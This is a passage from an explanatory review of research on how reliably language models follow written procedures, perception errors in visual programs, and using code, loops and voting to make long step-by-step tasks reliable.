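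Jin and colleagues also tested whether the programs' answers depend on the state, which is close to the test of control that ProTo lacked. They took 200 correctly solved questions from each of two benchmarks and edited the states while keeping the programs fixed. When an edit made a different answer correct, the programs gave the new answer 98.0% of the time on AlgoPuzzleVQA and 93.5% on PuzzleVQA. When an edit should have left the answer unchanged, it stayed correct in 100% and 98.5% of cases, respectively.

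These results are strong, but they come from programs that had already worked once, and they cover only the step from state to program output. In normal use, the model submits the final answer after the program runs, so it could still replace a correct result with a different answer, as Gemini sometimes did in the *VisualCoding* ablation. Returning the output of `solve(state)` directly would prevent this.

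### Mistakes that the code doesn't show

An explicit state can also contain a mistake about the image. Jin and colleagues took 1,709 questions that the model had answered incorrectly without tools and sorted them by the cause of the error. Vis2State corrected 75.9% of the search or computation errors but only 55.4% of the perception errors. Running code makes a search reliable, but it doesn't check whether a wall recorded in the state is also in the image.

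Perception remains a weakness even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual perception than on text.

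The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, since they started with ones that at least one of five models had failed. The models also had no tools, and cropping might have prevented some of the mistakes. Harder images cause many more errors. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

Suppose a model answered the question about mugs with this program, in which `find` and `ask` call vision models:

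```
mugs = find(image, "coffee mug")
count = 0
for mug in mugs:
    if not ask(mug, "Is steam rising from it?"):
        count = count + 1
```

A careful reader can see that the program mistakenly ignores the words "in the foreground". But the code doesn't show whether `find` missed a mug, because `mugs` has no contents until the program runs on an image. To catch a missed mug, a user needs to see the photograph with a box around each mug that `find` returned, and the answer from `ask` beside each box. VisProg's visual record and the written descriptions in Vision-Language Programs serve this purpose.

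Code that crops an image can hide even more, because it records the model's judgment about where to look only as numbers. A reader can't tell from `(1200, 640, 1380, 790)` whether the region contains the sign. Vis2State's coordinates are easier to interpret on a small grid, but a user still has to count squares to check them. Drawing the recorded walls, box and goal over the puzzle would make a misplaced wall much easier to notice.

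## Language models given a written procedure

A person can also give a general language model a written procedure and ask the model to carry it out. The model writes every result itself, without an interpreter to run the steps, so it is not guaranteed to perform each step as written.

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested 15 openly available models on arithmetic procedures, because software can check every step of these. One prompt gives the inputs x = 5 and y = 8 with the procedure on the left. The right-hand column shows the correct values, which the model has to work out:

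```
S1 = x              5
S2 = y              8
S3 = S1 + S2       13
S4 = S2 * S3      104
S5 = S4 / S2       13
S6 = S5 - S2        5
S7 = S2 * S6       40
```

The prompt tells the model to run the steps in order without skipping or optimizing any, show the value after each one, and put the final result in answer tags.

The test has 55,000 such procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest to 20% on the longest. Overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b.

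Models also did worse when a step could use older results. In the example, each step after the first combines the latest result with y. In harder versions, a step can use any of the last seven results. For the ten models that usually showed their steps, accuracy on procedures with mixed operations fell from 32.4% in the easiest version to 22.1% in the hardest.

For the same ten models, the average share of steps completed correctly before the first error fell from 89% in 5-step procedures to 28% in 95-step ones, although the number of correct steps rose from about 4 to 27. The first error was most often an arithmetic mistake. Using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step accounted for 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest.

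### What the written steps reveal

For seven of the models, 12% to 20% of all examples had a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step, so a reader can't assume that a correct answer came from correct steps. The share is larger among correct answers alone, which users are likely to trust. The table gives that larger share, calculated from Panda and colleagues' results, and how often the answer was wrong even though every step was right.

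| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers when every step was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.6% | 33% | 16% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0% | 29% | 26% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 46.4% | 41% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31.0% | 40% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 33% | 22% |
| Magistral Small | 47.2% | 39% | 14% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 33.8% | 37% | 11% |

A wrong step can be harmless. In the example above, S5 divides by the number that S4 multiplied by, so S5 always equals S3. A model could wrongly write 114 for S4, then write 13 for S5 and still reach 40. Some procedures contain steps whose results are never needed. Other steps are only rough approximations, which Panda and colleagues counted as wrong if they were off by more than 0.1%. With a tolerance of 1%, the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error rose from 52% to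 85%.

Conversely, the model can carry out the steps correctly and still get the final answer wrong. It may leave out the answer tags. Small rounding differences can also add up, because the check compares each step with the model's own earlier values, while the final answer has to match to three decimal places.

Counting the steps in an output is a poor way to tell whether they are correct, since only 36.9% of the outputs that showed the right number of steps had every step correct. Some models copied out the procedure with its step numbers but calculated only part of it. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in just 15.5% of its outputs, so its steps usually could not be checked.

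A reader therefore has to recalculate each step to know whether the model followed the procedure. A short program can do this for arithmetic, but the same program could have run the procedure instead of the model.

### Why the scores may be too low

Part of the decline comes from missing or badly formatted answers, which made up 28.8% of incorrect answers on 5-step procedures and 43.1% on 95-step ones. The prompt may have contributed, because it contains an instruction to give all the intermediate steps and then one to output only the tagged answer. Panda and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity.

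Repeated multiplication also produces large numbers, in one case above 10^190, which few people would ask a language model to handle without a calculator. But large numbers don't explain the whole decline, because even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% on those of 85 or 95 steps.

The procedures are synthetic arithmetic with no loops or branches, and Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models. The larger open models did very well on easy procedures. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of a sample limited to inputs between 0 and 1, either addition or mixed operations, and steps that needed no result earlier than the latest one. Its accuracy on the full test was 56.6%. The low averages therefore understate what a strong model can do with a simple procedure.

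### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A year earlier, a similar result had started a public argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped to zero as the puzzles grew.

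Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The models only had to carry out the algorithm, yet they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues because devising a solution should take much more computation than executing one. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps.

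In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. One objection is clearly right. A third puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to those cases as failures. That flaw doesn't affect the test with supplied algorithms, which used the other two puzzles.

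Lawsen also argued that the models hit output length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks. Yet most models failed before 9 disks, whose moves need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short, citing outputs that describe the pattern and then stop to avoid excessive length. Such outputs may show that a model knows the method, but they still fail to follow the procedure if the user asked for every move.

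Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This changes the task, because an interpreter then makes the 32,767 moves. The result suggests that the models could write the procedure correctly even when they couldn't carry it out themselves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an explanation that fits both sides' results. The models already know the plan, since they start out following it correctly, so supplying it adds little. They fail because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, then the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

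```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the Tower of Hanoi 53% of the time with 6 disks but only 8% of the time with 8 disks. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though accuracy per move stays the same.

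Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number, and a list of words whose numbers the model must add. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives models detailed pseudocode for a problem about lists of numbers, to rule out the possibility that they don't know the method. Accuracy still falls as the lists get longer, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The same curve fits accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi.

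But the errors sometimes concentrate in particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the solution strategy for Checker Jumping and measured their accuracy at every step. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Different models had trouble with different steps, so a person who writes a procedure can't easily predict which lines a particular model will get wrong.

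### Frontier models in 2026

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run code.

Each problem has a hidden formula made of many small terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data. It has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that out, and use what remains to identify the next term. There are 220 possible terms, so guessing succeeds less than 0.5% of the time. More known terms mean more calculation but no new kind of reasoning. With 255 known terms, about half of which are active in any row, the model has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms across the 32 rows.

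| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors prevented four of Sol's attempts in the last row.)

The models had to work out a method as well as carry it out, so they weren't following a procedure supplied by a person. They often found a method that worked on small problems and could apply it to large ones with code, but they couldn't carry out thousands of small operations in text.

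Koplow and colleagues also tested whether a program helps a language model when code execution is off. They let two small Qwen3 models solve a problem with code, left the successful program and its output in the conversation, and then turned off code execution for the next problem. Accuracy was 0.2% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and giving the models three chances to revise their answers didn't help.

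Models also make mistakes when they predict how software will behave. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as simulators of software environments. They were almost always right when an action changed nothing, but when an action changed the environment's state, they predicted the new state correctly only 19% to 25% of the time, even with reasoning turned on.

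*CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a specified change would alter a software service's later responses, which resembles editing a procedure and predicting the effect. Four current models predicted 54% to 62% of the affected steps correctly when given the correct earlier responses, and 23% to 33% without them. When the models had to continue from their own predictions, they usually made their first error within three calls.

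OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Koplow and colleagues' test, and these may manage longer procedures. Still, the 2026 results favor running code for any long procedure that must be followed exactly. Frontier models write such code well, and running it removes nearly all of the failures that appeared as procedures got longer.

### Letting ordinary code run the loop

Some steps can't be written as ordinary code, such as judging whether a customer's message is a complaint. In that case, code can still control the order and number of steps and call the model for one step at a time:

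```
while not solved(state):
    move, state = ask_model(state)
```

The model receives only the current state, so it can't lose its place in a long text or be influenced by its earlier mistakes. *Program Guided Agent* divided the work similarly, and ProTo also used fixed code to move the pointer through longer programs.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this design to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They wrote the loop and decided in advance what counted as a step. At each step, the model chose one move and wrote down the resulting position.

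A single pass through a million steps would almost certainly contain an error, so the system asks the model about each step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. Meyerson and colleagues completed the task with relatively small models that don't use extended reasoning. The system also discards answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, which often come with other mistakes.

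Voting only helps when the right answer is the most common one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct step to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé found this problem in Checker Jumping. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces on each side and 96% of those with 16, but none with 15, because it consistently made the same mistake on certain steps.

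LEAD addresses this by having the model look ahead when its answers for a step disagree. The model writes out eight steps at a time, from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD takes a vote on the overlapping predictions. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 pieces from 0% to 100%. A mistake that the model makes every time would still go undetected, since the look-ahead only starts when answers disagree.

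In this arrangement, the code determines which steps run and in what order, and it can save every input and output for inspection. The model may still perform a step incorrectly, but a person can test a single step on its own far more easily than a thousand steps in one long response.

### When the model writes the loop

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for texts that are too long for a model to read reliably. The model, rather than a person, writes the code for each request.

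The system stores the user's text as a variable in a Python environment. The model initially receives only a description of it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, split it up and call a language model on the pieces, often inside a loop. Python runs the code and keeps the results in other variables. The model receives a shortened version of anything the code prints and can write more code until it has an answer.

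Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. In one benchmark, OOLONG, the model must label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. The questions in OOLONG-Pairs are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length.

| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, without calls to a model | 36.0 | 43.9 |
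| Code, with calls to a model | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The scores are out of 100. Code accounts for much of the gain on pairs, since a loop can go through every pair. On OOLONG, code without model calls did worse than GPT-5 alone, probably because labeling an entry requires understanding it. The benchmarks have only 50 and 20 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

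For someone who wants to control the steps, a recursive language model differs from Meyerson and colleagues' system mainly in who decides on the procedure. The user states a goal, and the model chooses how to divide the work. The code records which calls took place, but the user can read it only after the model has written it, and the next request may produce a different program. The model can also write the final answer itself instead of returning a variable, so the answer may differ from what the code computed. The frozen programs in *VisualCoding* also come from a model, but they stay the same from one image to the next, so a person can check them once.

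### Training models to simulate code

Training can also make models better at following procedures. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, ran about 30 million Python functions and recorded how their variables changed line by line. Another language model turned these records into explanations in ordinary English, and the researchers discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output. They then trained small Qwen2.5 models on the rest.

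Training on this data raised accuracy on CruxEval-O, which tests whether models can predict what short functions return, from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The benefit was smaller after a second stage of training, which rewarded models for predicting the output of harder programs. On one set of competition programs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 79.7% with the English explanations and 75.7% without them.

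One use is checking code that is slow or hard to run. Maimon and colleagues had models write several solutions to a programming problem, simulate running each one on example inputs, and submit the one that seemed to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points, slightly less than running the tests would have.

The training doesn't ensure that a model's written steps are a complete record. The second stage rewards only the final output, and the English explanations are meant to leave out detail. For instance, an explanation might summarize a long loop as reversing a string, without listing each pass. That makes it easier to read, but someone looking for the pass where something went wrong would still need to run the code.
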